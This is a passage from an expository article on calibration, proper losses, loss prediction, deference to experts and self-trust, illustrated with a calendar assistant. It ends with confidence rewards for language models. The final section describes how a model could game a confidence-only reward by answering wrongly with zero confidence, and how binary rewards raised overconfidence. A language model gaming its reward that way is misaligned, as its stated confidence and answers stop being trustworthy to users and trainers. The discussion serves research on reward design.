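If the user accepts, an announcement of 0.65 adds 0.3 to the error of 3, while an announcement of 0.75 takes 0.3 off the error of 1. Weighted by the size of each error, the expected changes cancel:

1/4 × 3 × 0.3 = 3/4 × 1 × 0.3.

If she declines, both changes reverse direction and have a size of 0.7, so they cancel again. The expected sum of the squared errors therefore grows by at most 1 per invitation, however she answers. This means the errors grow no faster than the square root of the number of invitations, so the error per invitation shrinks towards zero.

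This assistant never reads the invitations, so it doesn't know whether a meeting is at 10 a.m. or 10 p.m. Its forecasts still become calibrated to within five points for any user who can't see the random choice in advance. Good calibration therefore doesn't prove that an agent knows anything about the user. A proper loss would show this, because it rewards forecasts that distinguish acceptances from refusals as well as forecasts that are calibrated.

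### How far the self-estimate misses

A more informative test compares the loss an agent expects on each case with the loss it incurs. In *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) ask when another program can predict an agent's losses better than the agent can. They start from a formula for the error in the agent's own estimate.

Let p be the forecast and y the outcome, which is 1 if the user accepts and 0 if she declines. The self-estimated loss H(p) is the height at p of the arch from the first section. The tangent to the arch at p gives the expected loss of the same forecast if she really accepts such invitations at another rate r:

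expected loss = H(p) + (r − p)H′(p),

where H′(p) is the slope of the arch at p. If she is certain to accept, r is 1, and if she is certain to decline, r is 0. Putting the actual outcome y in place of r therefore gives the loss on a single case:

loss = H(p) + (y − p)H′(p).

The slope is the loss if she accepts minus the loss if she declines.

For squared error, H(p) is p(1 − p) and H′(p) is 1 − 2p. Suppose the assistant forecasts 0.9 for a kind of invitation that the user accepts 70% of the time. It expects a loss of 0.09. The formula adds (0.7 − 0.9) × (−0.8) = 0.16, so the actual average loss is 0.25.

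The mistake adds only 0.04 to the assistant's loss compared with a correct forecast, but it makes the assistant's estimate of that loss wrong by 0.16. The error in the estimate leads the assistant to act when it should ask. It expects accepting without asking to waste one minute on average, but the true average is three minutes, which is longer than a query takes.

| Forecast | True acceptance rate | Self-estimated squared error | Actual average | Difference |
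|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 too low |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.04 too high |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.25 | none |

The last row shows a blind spot at p = 0.5, where the slope H′ is zero and the squared error is 0.25 whichever answer the user gives. An assistant that forecasts 0.5 for every invitation always knows its loss exactly, even if the user accepts nine out of ten. Gollakota and colleagues show that a strictly proper loss with a smooth curve has at most one such point, where the loss is the same for both outcomes. Near that point, even a large error in the forecast has little effect on the estimate of the loss.

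They suggest avoiding this by running the test with several losses that have different blind spots. For example, adding 0.4 to the squared error whenever the user accepts moves the blind spot to 0.7. The loss remains strictly proper because the added amount doesn't depend on the forecast. The assistant that always forecasts 0.5 then expects a loss of 0.45, but its average loss is 0.61 if the user accepts 90% of the time.

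### A second predictor as the test

The test itself trains a second program, called a loss predictor, on past cases to predict the agent's loss on new ones. Its advantage is the improvement in squared error over the agent's own estimate:

advantage = average of (loss − self-estimate)² − average of (loss − second prediction)².

Gollakota and colleagues distinguish loss predictors by the information they use. The simplest uses only the agent's forecast. Others also use the agent's inputs, such as the time and sender of an invitation. The most powerful can also use the internal calculations of the agent's network, or outside information the agent never had.

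The user whose answers come in streaks shows why the inputs matter. The assistant forecasts 0.7 for every invitation and expects a loss of 0.21, which is exactly its average loss. A loss predictor that sees only the forecast can't improve on this. One that also sees her last answer can predict 0.15 after an acceptance and 0.35 after a refusal, and both figures are right on average. Since 70% of invitations follow an acceptance, its advantage is

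0.7 × 0.06² + 0.3 × 0.14² = 0.0084.

The assistant is calibrated overall but not within the two groups. Multicalibration is the stricter requirement that forecasts be calibrated within every group that some set of tests can pick out. Hébert-Johnson and three other computer scientists introduced it in 2018 as a standard of fairness, so that a model could not be accurate for the population as a whole while misjudging a minority. A test here is a function c that gives each case a weight between −1 and 1, and the multicalibration error (MCE) is the largest average, ignoring its sign, that any test in the set produces:

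MCE = largest |average of (y − p) × c|.

This resembles the requirement in Dawid's theorem, where the tester may pick any group of days in advance. A coherent forecaster is certain that it will pass every such test, and the loss predictor searches for a test that the forecaster fails.

The main theorem of Gollakota and colleagues links the two quantities. For a set F of loss predictors f, the matching tests are

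c = (f − H(p)) × H′(p).

Each one gives more weight to cases where f disagrees strongly with the agent's own estimate and where the forecast is far from the blind spot. The theorem states that

½ × (largest advantage in F) ≤ MCE ≤ √(largest advantage in F′),

where F′ is a slightly larger set, which also contains predictions that move only part of the way from the self-estimate towards f, or move away from f instead. All predictions stay between 0 and 1.

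The left-hand inequality means that a loss predictor with an advantage of A reveals a multicalibration error of at least A/2. To see why, let d be the second prediction minus the self-estimate. The self-estimate misses the actual loss by (y − p)H′(p), so expanding the squares gives

advantage = 2 × average of d(y − p)H′(p) − average of d².

Dropping the last term cannot make the right-hand side smaller, so half the advantage is at most the average of (y − p) × dH′(p), where dH′(p) is one of the tests.

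The right-hand inequality means that if some test finds a multicalibration error of size b, a loss predictor in F′ has an advantage of at least b². One such predictor moves the self-estimate by a fraction b of the difference d, in the direction the test indicates. By the same expansion, its advantage is at least 2b² − b² = b².

In the example, if F contains only the predictor that is given the user's last answer, the multicalibration error is also 0.0084, which is between the theorem's limits of 0.0042 and 0.092. The upper limit is loose because of the square root, so a small advantage doesn't rule out a much larger multicalibration error.

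A second predictor can therefore beat the agent's self-estimate exactly when the agent is miscalibrated on some group that the predictor can identify, provided the forecasts there are not at the blind spot. Passing the test is more convincing when the set F is broader. If no predictor in F uses her last answer, the assistant will pass. The test also needs enough data. In the example, the expected advantage reaches twice its standard error after about 60 invitations, not counting the data needed to discover that her last answer matters.

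An agent that fails the test can use the result to improve its forecasts. If the assistant starts forecasting 0.85 after an acceptance and 0.35 after a refusal, its average squared error falls from 0.21 to about 0.16, and the loss predictor loses its advantage. Some neural networks have one output that makes the forecast and another that predicts its loss. The theorem implies that if the second output predicts the loss much better than the self-estimate does at the end of training, the forecast could have been better. Gollakota and colleagues still see a use for such networks, because the second output may help find errors during training. Some systems, such as networks that outline objects in an image, also produce no probabilities from which to compute a self-estimate.

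A loss predictor's advantage means something different if the predictor has information the model lacks. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses a model trained only on X-rays but also has doctors' notes. A program that reads the notes may predict the model's errors well even if the model has learned everything it can from the images. Similarly, a program with access to the user's flight bookings could predict when the calendar assistant will fail. The remedy is to give the assistant the bookings, since it can't learn about her flights from the invitations alone.

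Users may also care about different losses, since one may mind wrongly accepted meetings most and another may mind missed ones. Gollakota and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can train one predictor whose self-estimates nearly match the best loss predictor in F for every proper loss that changes smoothly enough with the forecast. This avoids training a separate loss predictor for each user, but it requires a learning method that can reliably find patterns of the kind in F.

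### Experiments on borrowers and bank customers

Gollakota and colleagues tested the connection on two public datasets about people's behaviour. One records whether credit-card customers defaulted, and the other whether bank customers responded to a marketing campaign. The researchers defined 13 subgroups in the first and 15 in the second by combining features such as occupation, education and gender.

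They trained naive Bayes, support vector machines, random forests, logistic regression, decision trees and small neural networks as base predictors. For each subgroup, they measured a smoothed average gap between forecasts and observed frequencies, and took the largest gap as the multicalibration error. They then trained decision trees, boosted trees (XGBoost), support vector regression and a neural network as loss predictors, which predict squared error from the inputs and the forecast.

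The worse a base predictor's multicalibration error, the larger the advantage of the loss predictors. This pattern held across the base predictors and for all four kinds of loss predictor. The researchers then looked within subgroups, using only the neural network as loss predictor. For naive Bayes, support vector machines and decision trees, it had a larger advantage on the subgroups with worse calibration. For logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, which were well calibrated overall, the advantage was negligible even within subgroups. (Decision trees were a surprise, since the researchers had listed them among the models that are usually well calibrated without adjustment.)

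These results support using loss prediction as a practical check, but they do not test the theorem directly. The largest calibration gap among 13 or 15 chosen subgroups differs from the theorem's MCE, which covers all the tests built from F and gives less weight to forecasts near the blind spot. The datasets are also only partly like a personal assistant's records. They describe many people once each, whereas a user model has to learn about one person from repeated decisions. An assistant with a few dozen invitations also has far less data for training a second predictor.

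### Deciding which cases to hand back

An agent that makes queries needs to know which of its forecasts are least reliable. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, study this problem for classifiers that answer only when their confidence is high enough. They compare each classifier with an imaginary oracle that makes the same predictions but answers all the correct ones before any wrong ones. If the classifier is right on 70% of all cases, the oracle is 100% accurate when it answers up to 70% of them, and its accuracy is 0.7/c when it answers a larger share c.

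Rabanser and Papernot prove that the shortfall from the oracle is at most the sum of several errors, which come from outcomes nobody could predict, the limits of the model, ranking cases in the wrong order, and the small size of the test sample. In practice, imperfect training and changes in the data add to the shortfall.

Ordinary recalibration typically corrects each confidence value but keeps the values in the same order, so a classifier that must answer a fixed share of cases answers the same ones as before. Recalibration is more useful for an assistant with a fixed threshold, such as 0.8. If its forecasts of 0.9 come true only 70% of the time, correcting them to 0.7 stops it from accepting those invitations without asking. But the correction applies equally to every invitation with the same forecast, so it can't separate out the ones the assistant is most likely to get wrong.

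The assistant that always forecasts 0.7 for the user with streaks is already calibrated. Suppose it predicts "accept" for 70% of the invitations and makes no prediction for the rest. If it chooses those invitations at random, it is right 70% of the time. If it chooses the ones that follow an acceptance, which are also 70% of the total, it is right 85% of the time. The oracle would be right every time. If her last answer is the only useful clue, the remaining 15-point gap comes from randomness in her answers.

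Rabanser and Papernot tested four confidence scores on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories, using three sizes of neural network. The baseline score was the highest probability the network gave to any category. Temperature scaling, a common recalibration method, divides the network's raw scores by a number T before turning them into probabilities, which is equivalent to using a confidence parameter β of 1/T. It consistently improved calibration but left the shortfall from the oracle largely unchanged. Self-adaptive training, which relabels uncertain examples during training, slightly improved calibration and slightly reduced the shortfall. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the shortfall the most, because it changed how the cases ranked by confidence.

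Only the models with self-adaptive training and the averaged networks could reliably predict their own loss, which fits the link that Gollakota and colleagues found. Rabanser and Papernot go further and argue that a model is close to the oracle if no second predictor can identify its mistakes better than its own confidence does. This holds only when the outcomes are largely predictable. Suppose a user tosses a coin to decide on every invitation. No loss predictor can beat a forecast of 0.5, yet the assistant is right on only half of the invitations it answers, while the oracle is right on every one until it has answered half of the invitations.

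They also found that the shortfall grows when new data differ from the training data. It grew as they corrupted test images more severely, and it was also large for a cancer detector tested on images from a different hospital. The classifiers were often confident but wrong in these conditions. A loss predictor also learns from past cases, so if the user takes a new job, the assistant has to repeat the test on her new answers before relying on the old result.

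## When it is rational to rely on a forecaster that doubts itself

An agent often has to choose between its own probabilities and another forecaster's before it has enough outcomes to test either. Philosophers study this choice as a question of deference and call the other forecaster the expert, which may be a person, a better model or the agent's own later self. The standard rule for deferring to experts fails when the expert doubts its own judgement.

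### Immodesty

The agent could try to settle the matter by computing each forecaster's expected loss from its own probabilities. But its own probabilities always come out best under a strictly proper loss, as the previous section noted, and philosophers call this property immodesty. For models A and B of the weighting example, which forecast 0.7 and 0.99, the expected squared errors are 0.21 and 0.29 by A's probabilities, but 0.09 and 0.01 by B's. Each model can consistently rely on itself, but at most one of them deserves it. (Similarly, as Dawid proved, every coherent forecaster is certain of its own calibration.)

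The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1971 that nobody can trust a method that estimates some rival to be more accurate, because a person who trusted it would switch to the rival. Lewis compared such a method to a consumer magazine that recommends a competing magazine over itself.

Blackwell and Drucker (2017), in *When Propriety Is Improper*, deny that Lewis's argument supports proper losses, even though these are the losses that make every forecast immodest. As the first section showed, an assistant that believes 0.7 and measures itself by absolute error expects to do better by forecasting 1. It can remove this conflict either by adopting a proper loss or by raising its forecast to 1. If it raises its forecast, it expects no error and is therefore immodest. Lewis's argument rules out combining 0.7 with absolute error, but it gives no reason to reject the loss instead of the forecast.

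Blackwell and Drucker also warn that the argument can become circular. Lewis's argument is persuasive because the agent can see, by its own standard of accuracy, that it has a better alternative. If a theorist imposes a different standard because it would make the agent immodest, the theorist assumes what the argument was meant to establish.

The philosopher James Joyce offered a separate reason in 2009. If someone knows that a coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, then 0.7 is the right probability for heads, and a measure of accuracy that gives 1 a better expected score must be at fault. Joyce argued that any coherent set of probabilities could match the known chances, so an acceptable measure has to make all of them immodest. Pérez Carballo, in *Generalized Immodesty Principles in Epistemic Utility Theory*, traces the usual case for strict propriety to two independent claims, including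 the similar claim that any coherent set of probabilities can sometimes be rational.

Blackwell and Drucker reject that claim. Someone could be certain that the chance of rain is 1 and also certain that it will stay dry. These probabilities are coherent, but nobody could arrive at them by learning the chances.

The objection is weak for a user model. The counterexample requires a forecaster with opinions about both an event and its chance, but the calendar assistant only gives probabilities for what its user will do. Any number from 0 to 1 could be the right probability for an invitation. Its designers also have a practical reason to choose a proper loss, since absolute error led the weighting algorithm to favor the wrong model.

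Campbell-Moore and Levinstein, in *Strict Propriety is Weak*, point out that the main argument supports only weak propriety, which allows other forecasts to do equally well. A count of wrong guesses is weakly proper. They derive strict propriety by adding two conditions: a forecast closer to the truth must always score better, and the total score must be the sum of the scores for the separate statements. The count fails the first condition because it gives forecasts of 0.7 and 0.99 the same score when the user accepts.

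*Should agents be immodest?* (2020) argues that agents with limited abilities who cooperate, as jurors do, may rationally be modest.

### Why reflection fails

Suppose the assistant gives a 0.5 probability that the user wants a call with a new supplier. She has written an ambiguous message about the supplier, which a larger model can interpret but the assistant can't. If she wants the call, the correct reading of the message gives a 0.9 probability that she does. If she doesn't want it, the correct reading gives a 0.2 probability that she does. The larger model always arrives at the correct reading, but it can't be certain that it has. When it gives 0.9, it leaves a 0.1 probability that she doesn't want the call, in which case the correct reading would have given 0.2. It is therefore only 90% sure that it has read the message correctly.

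Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues call such an expert modest in *Deference Done Better* (2021), using the word in a different sense from Lewis. The larger model still assigns its own probability a higher expected accuracy than any other particular number, but it assigns a probability below 1 to that number being the expert one.

The standard principle of deference is reflection, which requires the assistant to adopt the expert's probabilities on learning what they are. If π stands for the assistant's probabilities, P for the expert's, whatever they turn out to be, and ρ for one particular set of probabilities, then

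π(q | P = ρ) = ρ(q) for every statement q.

In the example, the assistant can't follow Reflection, which requires it to have a credence of 0.9 when it learns that the larger model's forecast is 0.9. The larger model gives that forecast only if the user wants the call, so on learning it the assistant should become certain that she does.

Any modest expert gives a probability below 1 to the statement that the expert's probabilities are ρ, but someone who supposes that statement is true must give it a probability of 1. Reflection requires the two probabilities to match, so it allows deference only to experts who are sure of themselves. Yet people sensibly defer to doctors and colleagues who have doubts.

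Under a popular repair, New Reflection, the assistant adopts the probabilities the expert would have after learning that it is the expert. The larger model would then become certain, as the assistant does, so the two agree. But the repair is too permissive. A different forecaster might give the truth a probability of only 0.2, whatever the truth is. If it learned which of its two possible forecasts was the expert one, it too could work out the truth, so New Reflection allows the assistant to defer to it. Yet anyone who let this forecaster choose between two even bets on the user's answer would lose every time.

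### Total Trust

Dorst and colleagues propose that deferring to an expert means preferring its probabilities to one's own for any decision. The expert supplies only the probabilities, and the person who defers still decides what counts as a good outcome. Dorst and colleagues then look for an equivalent condition on the probabilities themselves.

The condition is Total Trust. Let X be any quantity, such as the number of minutes that a choice would save the user. The assistant totally trusts the expert if, for every X and every threshold t,

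(assistant's estimate of X, given that the expert's estimate is at least t) ≥ t.

An estimate of X is the probability-weighted average of the values X might have. X can be any quantity, including the negative of another, so the same condition covers low estimates. If the assistant learns that the expert's estimate is at most t, its own must be at most t. Unlike reflection, Total Trust lets the assistant's estimate be more extreme than the expert's, as when the assistant becomes certain after learning that the forecast is 0.9.

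The larger model passes this test. Let X be x if the user wants the call and y if she doesn't, with x at least as large as y. The expert's estimate is 0.9x + 0.1y if she wants the call and 0.2x + 0.8y if she doesn't. If only the first estimate reaches t, the assistant learns that she wants the call and its estimate becomes x, which is at least 0.9x + 0.1y and so at least t. If both reach t, the assistant learns nothing and keeps its estimate of 0.5x + 0.5y, which is at least 0.2x + 0.8y and so at least t. The argument is the same when y is larger.

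The benefit to the assistant depends on the decision. As in the first section, suppose wrongly accepting has a loss of t and wrongly declining has a loss of 1 − t, which makes t the threshold for accepting.

| Threshold t | Average loss with the assistant's own 0.5 | Average loss with the expert's probability |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.2 | t/2, because it always accepts | t/2, because it always accepts |
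| 0.2 to 0.5 | t/2, because it always accepts | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | (1 − t)/2, because it always declines | 0 |
| above 0.9 | (1 − t)/2, because it always declines | (1 − t)/2, because it always declines |

The expert's probability is never worse than the assistant's own forecast, and it is better at every threshold between 0.2 and 0.9. Its expected squared error is 0.025, compared with 0.25 for the assistant's forecast.

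Dorst and colleagues prove that Total Trust is equivalent to preferring the expert's probabilities for every decision, if the number of possibilities is finite. Suppose there are two options, and let X be the gain from choosing the first over the second. The expert chooses the first when its estimate of X is at least zero. Under Total Trust, the assistant's own estimate of X, given that the expert's is at least zero, is also at least zero, so the assistant expects no loss from the choice. The same argument applies when the expert chooses the second option.

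Total Trust is also equivalent to the assistant expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as its own under every strictly proper loss. The losses must cover estimates of every quantity, such as minutes saved, as well as probabilities of single statements. If they cover only those probabilities, the result is a weaker condition called Simple Trust, which means that the assistant gives a statement a probability of at least t when it learns that the expert does.

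The difference matters when the user can answer in three ways. Suppose booking a room now saves her 29 minutes if she accepts, wastes 3 if she declines and wastes 13 if she proposes another time.

| Whose probabilities | She accepts | She declines | She proposes another time | Expected minutes saved by booking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.27 | −0.26 |
| Expert's, if she will accept | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 6.9 |
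| Expert's, if she will decline | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Expert's, if she will propose another time | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

Dorst and colleagues found these probabilities by computer. The assistant has Simple Trust in the expert, and it expects the expert to be more accurate than itself about every yes-or-no statement under every strictly proper loss of the usual kind. Even so, it should not let the expert decide about the room, because the expert would book it whatever her answer will be, and the assistant expects booking to waste time. The example refuted Dorst's conjecture that a slightly stronger version of Simple Trust would be enough.

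Total Trust in an expert has two conditions. First, each of the expert's possible forecasts must be a weighted average of its other possible forecasts and the forecast it would make after learning that it had judged correctly. The larger model's forecast of 0.9, for example, gives a weight of 7/8 to certainty and 1/8 to its other possible forecast, 0.2. Second, the assistant's own probability must be a weighted average of the expert's possible forecasts. An assistant that already gave the call a 0.95 probability should therefore not defer to a model that can only forecast 0.9 or 0.2. If accepting were right only above a probability of 0.92, the model would always decline, and the assistant would expect to do better alone.

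### Why one proper loss is not enough

An agent that compares forecasters will usually pick one loss, such as squared error. As the first section showed, squared error weights all the threshold losses equally. Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that every proper loss for yes-or-no events is a weighted mixture of threshold losses, apart from a term that the forecast can't affect. The weight on each threshold t is zero or positive, and the loss is strictly proper if no range of thresholds has zero weight. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) presents the proof more accessibly and extends it to estimates of other quantities.

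A mixture can give a good overall result even when the results at some thresholds are bad. In an example adapted from Dorst and colleagues, a forecaster gives half of the invitations a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.4. The user wants 80% of the first group and none of the second. The assistant knows these rates but must decide whether to defer before it sees a forecast. Without deferring, it gives every invitation a probability of 0.4, the overall rate.

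| Average per invitation | Assistant's own 0.4 | Forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.24 | 0.165 |
| Logarithmic loss | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Minutes wasted, if wrongly accepting takes 17 and wrongly declining takes 3 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

The forecaster scores better than the assistant on both of the usual losses, but in the last row its advice wastes more of the user's time. With these penalties, accepting makes sense only when the probability is above 17/20, or 0.85. The forecaster gives 0.9, so it advises accepting even though the true rate is only 0.8. It makes the same mistake at every threshold between 0.8 and 0.9. A strictly proper loss with nearly all its weight in that range would rank the forecaster below the assistant, but squared error puts only a tenth of its weight there.

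For a single yes-or-no question, Simple Trust rules out all such cases. At threshold t, the expert accepts when its probability is at least t. Simple Trust implies that the assistant's probability is then also at least t, so accepting is right by the assistant's own probabilities. The same holds for refusals. An expert that is at least as good at every threshold is also at least as good under every mixture of thresholds, and so under every proper loss. Conversely, if trust fails at some threshold, a proper loss concentrated around that threshold will reveal it. Benjamin Levinstein proved the full equivalence in 2019.

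A forecaster can pass this test without being calibrated. Suppose it gives four equally common kinds of invitation probabilities of 1, 0.6, 0.6 and 0, and the user wants only the first two kinds. She then wants only half of the invitations forecast at 0.6, so reflection fails even if the forecaster has no doubts about itself. But she wants two-thirds of those forecast at 0.6 or higher and one-third of those forecast at 0.6 or lower, so the assistant should still prefer the forecaster's probabilities to its own constant 0.5. The assistant would do even better if it could see each forecast and correct it.

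The demand for accuracy under every proper loss is controversial, because some philosophers hold that squared error is the only reasonable measure. Dorst and colleagues reply that expected squared error alone doesn't guarantee even Simple Trust. They suggest that people may be free to choose among the proper measures, that people may be unsure which one is correct, or that there may be no fact about this. An assistant has a more practical reason to consider all of them, since it may not know in advance which thresholds its decisions will involve. If it knows the thresholds will all be near 0.85, it can use a loss that concentrates its weight there.

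### A standard for learners

Total Trust compares expectations, which an agent computes from probabilities it already has. A learning agent also needs a standard it can apply to a record of forecasts and outcomes. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) provides one for forecasters who don't know what decisions people will base on their forecasts.

U-calibration compares the forecaster with one that always predicts the overall acceptance rate. The forecaster's regret is its total loss minus that of this constant forecast, and its U-calibration error is the largest regret under any proper loss with values between −1 and 1. (In the section on weighting algorithms, regret was measured against the best of several models.) The regret of an agent that acts on the forecasts is how much better it would have done by acting on the constant forecast.

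Over 100 typical invitations, the overconfident forecaster of 0.9 and 0.4 has a regret of −7.5 under squared error, so it beats the constant forecast by that measure. But a user with the 17-minute and 3-minute penalties wastes 170 minutes by following it, compared with 120 by following the constant forecast. Over 10,000 invitations, her regret would grow to 5,000 minutes. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that optimising a single loss, such as squared error, cannot guarantee low regret for every agent. That guarantee holds if and only if the U-calibration error grows more slowly than the number of forecasts.

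Calibrated forecasts also give the guarantee, but calibration is a stricter condition than any decision requires. For example, an assistant might add a tiny random amount to a correct forecast of 0.6 each time, so that it never gives the same number twice. Every group of equal forecasts then contains a single invitation, so the frequency in each group is 0 or 1, and the average gap between forecast and frequency is about 0.48. By this measure the assistant is badly miscalibrated, though its forecasts are almost as useful as before.

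U-calibration is also faster to achieve. Kleinberg and colleagues give a randomised algorithm whose expected U-calibration error after T forecasts is of the order of √T, even for the worst sequence of answers. They cite a proof that worst-case calibration error must grow faster than this, because no algorithm can do better than T^0.528. The best earlier upper bound they cite for calibration error is of the order of T^(2/3). For 10,000 forecasts, √T is 100 and T^(2/3) is about 464, ignoring constants.

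An agent can measure the error without checking every proper loss. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the worst threshold loss gives the error to within a factor of two. They call these losses V-shaped because the arch of expected losses becomes two straight lines that meet at t. The calendar assistant could therefore compute its regret at each threshold and take the largest.

The shortcut fails for three or more possible answers, as Simple Trust did for the room booking. A forecaster can be well calibrated for each answer separately and still have a large U-calibration error for all of them together. With four or more answers, no family of losses with a finite number of parameters can serve the purpose that V-shaped losses serve for two. Kleinberg and colleagues do give an algorithm for K answers with an error of order K√T, but its guarantee covers each loss separately, not the worst loss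 in hindsight.

Low U-calibration error is also a modest achievement, because the comparison is with a constant forecast. An assistant that always states the correct overall rate has no error. Low error means that nobody who acts on the forecasts does much worse than they would with that rate. To tell whether its model has learned anything about the user, an agent must look for negative regret, which means the forecasts did better than the constant rate.

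### Trusting a better-informed later self

*Deference Done Right* lists an agent's own future probabilities among its examples of experts. The calendar assistant defers to its later self whenever it postpones an answer until it has read more of the user's messages.

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for postponing a decision to look at free evidence in 1967. An agent that updates by Bayes' rule and maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking, because it can still choose whatever it would have chosen before, and it will choose something else only if that seems better.

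An assistant has a forecast of 0.6 for a supplier call, where a wrong answer wastes ten minutes and asking the user takes two. If it decides now, it asks. If it reads her notes first, its forecast is equally likely to become 0.9 or 0.3. At 0.9 it accepts, with an expected waste of one minute, and at 0.3 it asks, which takes two, so the average is one and a half minutes. Its self-estimated loss also falls, from 0.24 to an average of 0.15. Under squared error, the expected reduction always equals the variance of the later forecast, which here is 0.3², or 0.09.

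Both gains are expectations that the assistant computes from its present probabilities. If those are wrong, the notes may mislead it in practice. Good's theorem also requires the later self to know what it has observed and to update on it correctly. Dorst and colleagues show how little ambiguity it takes to remove the benefit. Suppose the assistant gives each of three answers a probability of 1/3, and will later read a message that leaves it with one of these forecasts:

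| What she will answer | Later probability of accepting | Of declining | Of another time |
|---|---|---|---|
| She accepts | 8/16 | 4/16 | 4/16 |
| She declines | 6/16 | 8/16 | 2/16 |
| She proposes another time | 4/16 | 4/16 | 8/16 |

Nobody who thinks she might decline should totally trust the later forecasts, even though each one favours the true answer. Suppose an option gains five minutes if she accepts, loses one if she declines and loses ten if she proposes another time. The later assistant expects to gain from this option, by 1/8 of a minute, only when it has the forecast in the middle row, so it takes the option exactly when she is going to decline, and loses a minute. If the middle row were 5/16, 8/16 and 3/16, the later assistant would refuse the option, and the present assistant could totally trust the later one.

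A bookmaker could exploit the failure. Today, the assistant would pay 0.1 for a bet that returns 1 if she declines, because it gives that a probability of 1/3. Tomorrow, the bookmaker offers the assistant the option just described. If she declines, the assistant gains 1 from the bet and loses 1 on the option. If she gives another answer, the assistant refuses the option and the bet returns nothing. Either way, it loses the 0.1 it paid. Dorst and colleagues prove that someone can construct such a pair of offers exactly when, for at least one decision, the agent does not prefer its later probabilities.

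Good's theorem also doesn't cover an agent that learns by calculating. A perfect Bayesian reasoner already knows every consequence of its beliefs, but a real assistant may need an hour to work out whether 20 meetings can fit into a week. Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues addressed this in *Logical Induction* (2016). A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes, so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits from it at bounded risk.

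Their self-trust theorem closely resembles Simple Trust. Roughly, for a statement φ and a threshold p,

(present probability of φ, given that its later probability is above p) ≥ p,

with an error that shrinks to zero as the inductor keeps running. The theorem uses a slightly blurred threshold, because the inductor can't always tell on which side of p its later probability will fall.

The theorem guarantees this self-trust only in the long run and gives no point at which an agent can start to rely on it. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) note in *Understanding Trust* that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, because it hasn't yet had time to make them coherent. The theorem also covers only one statement at a time, so, like Simple Trust in the room-booking example, it doesn't by itself justify handing over every decision.

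### Having no wish to change the later self

A later self that knows more doesn't always make better decisions by the earlier self's standards. In a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. After heads, an agent that updates on what it sees will refuse, because paying would then only lose it money. The earlier self would therefore like to force the better-informed later self to pay. Good's theorem doesn't apply here, because the payout after tails depends on what the agent would do after heads.

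Demski and colleagues define trust with such cases in mind. One agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other agent when given the opportunity. The definition is relative to a list of possible modifications, and the two agents may be earlier and later stages of the same agent. Total Trust compares two sets of probabilities, whereas this definition covers everything that affects the later agent's choices.

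They study agents that follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Such an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in, so it pays the $10. They ask whether the agent would ever strictly prefer to modify itself, and give three theorems, which they describe as mathematical sketches.

The first result concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, with an action for every possible observation. It assumes a fair world, where payoffs depend on what the agent does and not on how it thinks. For every policy that includes self-modification, there is then an equally good one that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent has no reason to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes only one choice, and so never has to trust a later decision, and because no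 realistic agent could plan for every observation in advance.

The second theorem concerns an agent that chooses one action at a time, which can fail to coordinate with itself. For example, someone offers it a red and a green button, erases its memory of the choice, and offers them again. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it presses red this time too, and an earlier self would want to change this. The theorem excludes such cases by assumption, and Demski and colleagues concede that the agent's trust then rests on a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good.

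The third theorem comes closer to real self-trust. The agent doesn't know which action it will take later, but it knows the rule it will use to choose. From this and four other assumptions, it can work out that changing the later choice wouldn't help. One of these assumptions is that it estimates the value of the later choice to be at least as high as it would if it already knew the best choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before finding the move. A calendar assistant would have to know how well it will handle next month's invitations before seeing them.

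The third theorem also limits each modification to changing the agent's response to one observation. Demski and colleagues expect that researchers can relax this limit considerably, but not remove it for agents that learn. A permanent change affects infinitely many later decisions, so the agent can never observe all the consequences and learn whether the change was good.

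## Language models rewarded for stating their confidence

A language model that answers a question and then states its confidence is forecasting whether its own answer is right. It chooses that answer, whereas the calendar assistant did not choose the events it forecast, since other people send the invitations. If the model's training rewards only accurate confidence, it can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero.

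### A reward for the answer and the confidence

Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and an algorithm makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. For mathematics and factual questions, the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and a confident mistake gets the same reward as an admission of ignorance. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained the model Qwen3-8B this way and tested it on competition mathematics. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its overconfidence also grew.

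Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a penalty for inaccurate confidence. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and it receives

reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer earns 1 at full confidence and nothing at zero confidence. A wrong answer earns nothing at zero confidence and loses 1 at full confidence.

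Suppose the answer has a probability p of being right. By the formula for expected squared error in the first section, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − p) + (q − p)²] = p² − (q − p)².

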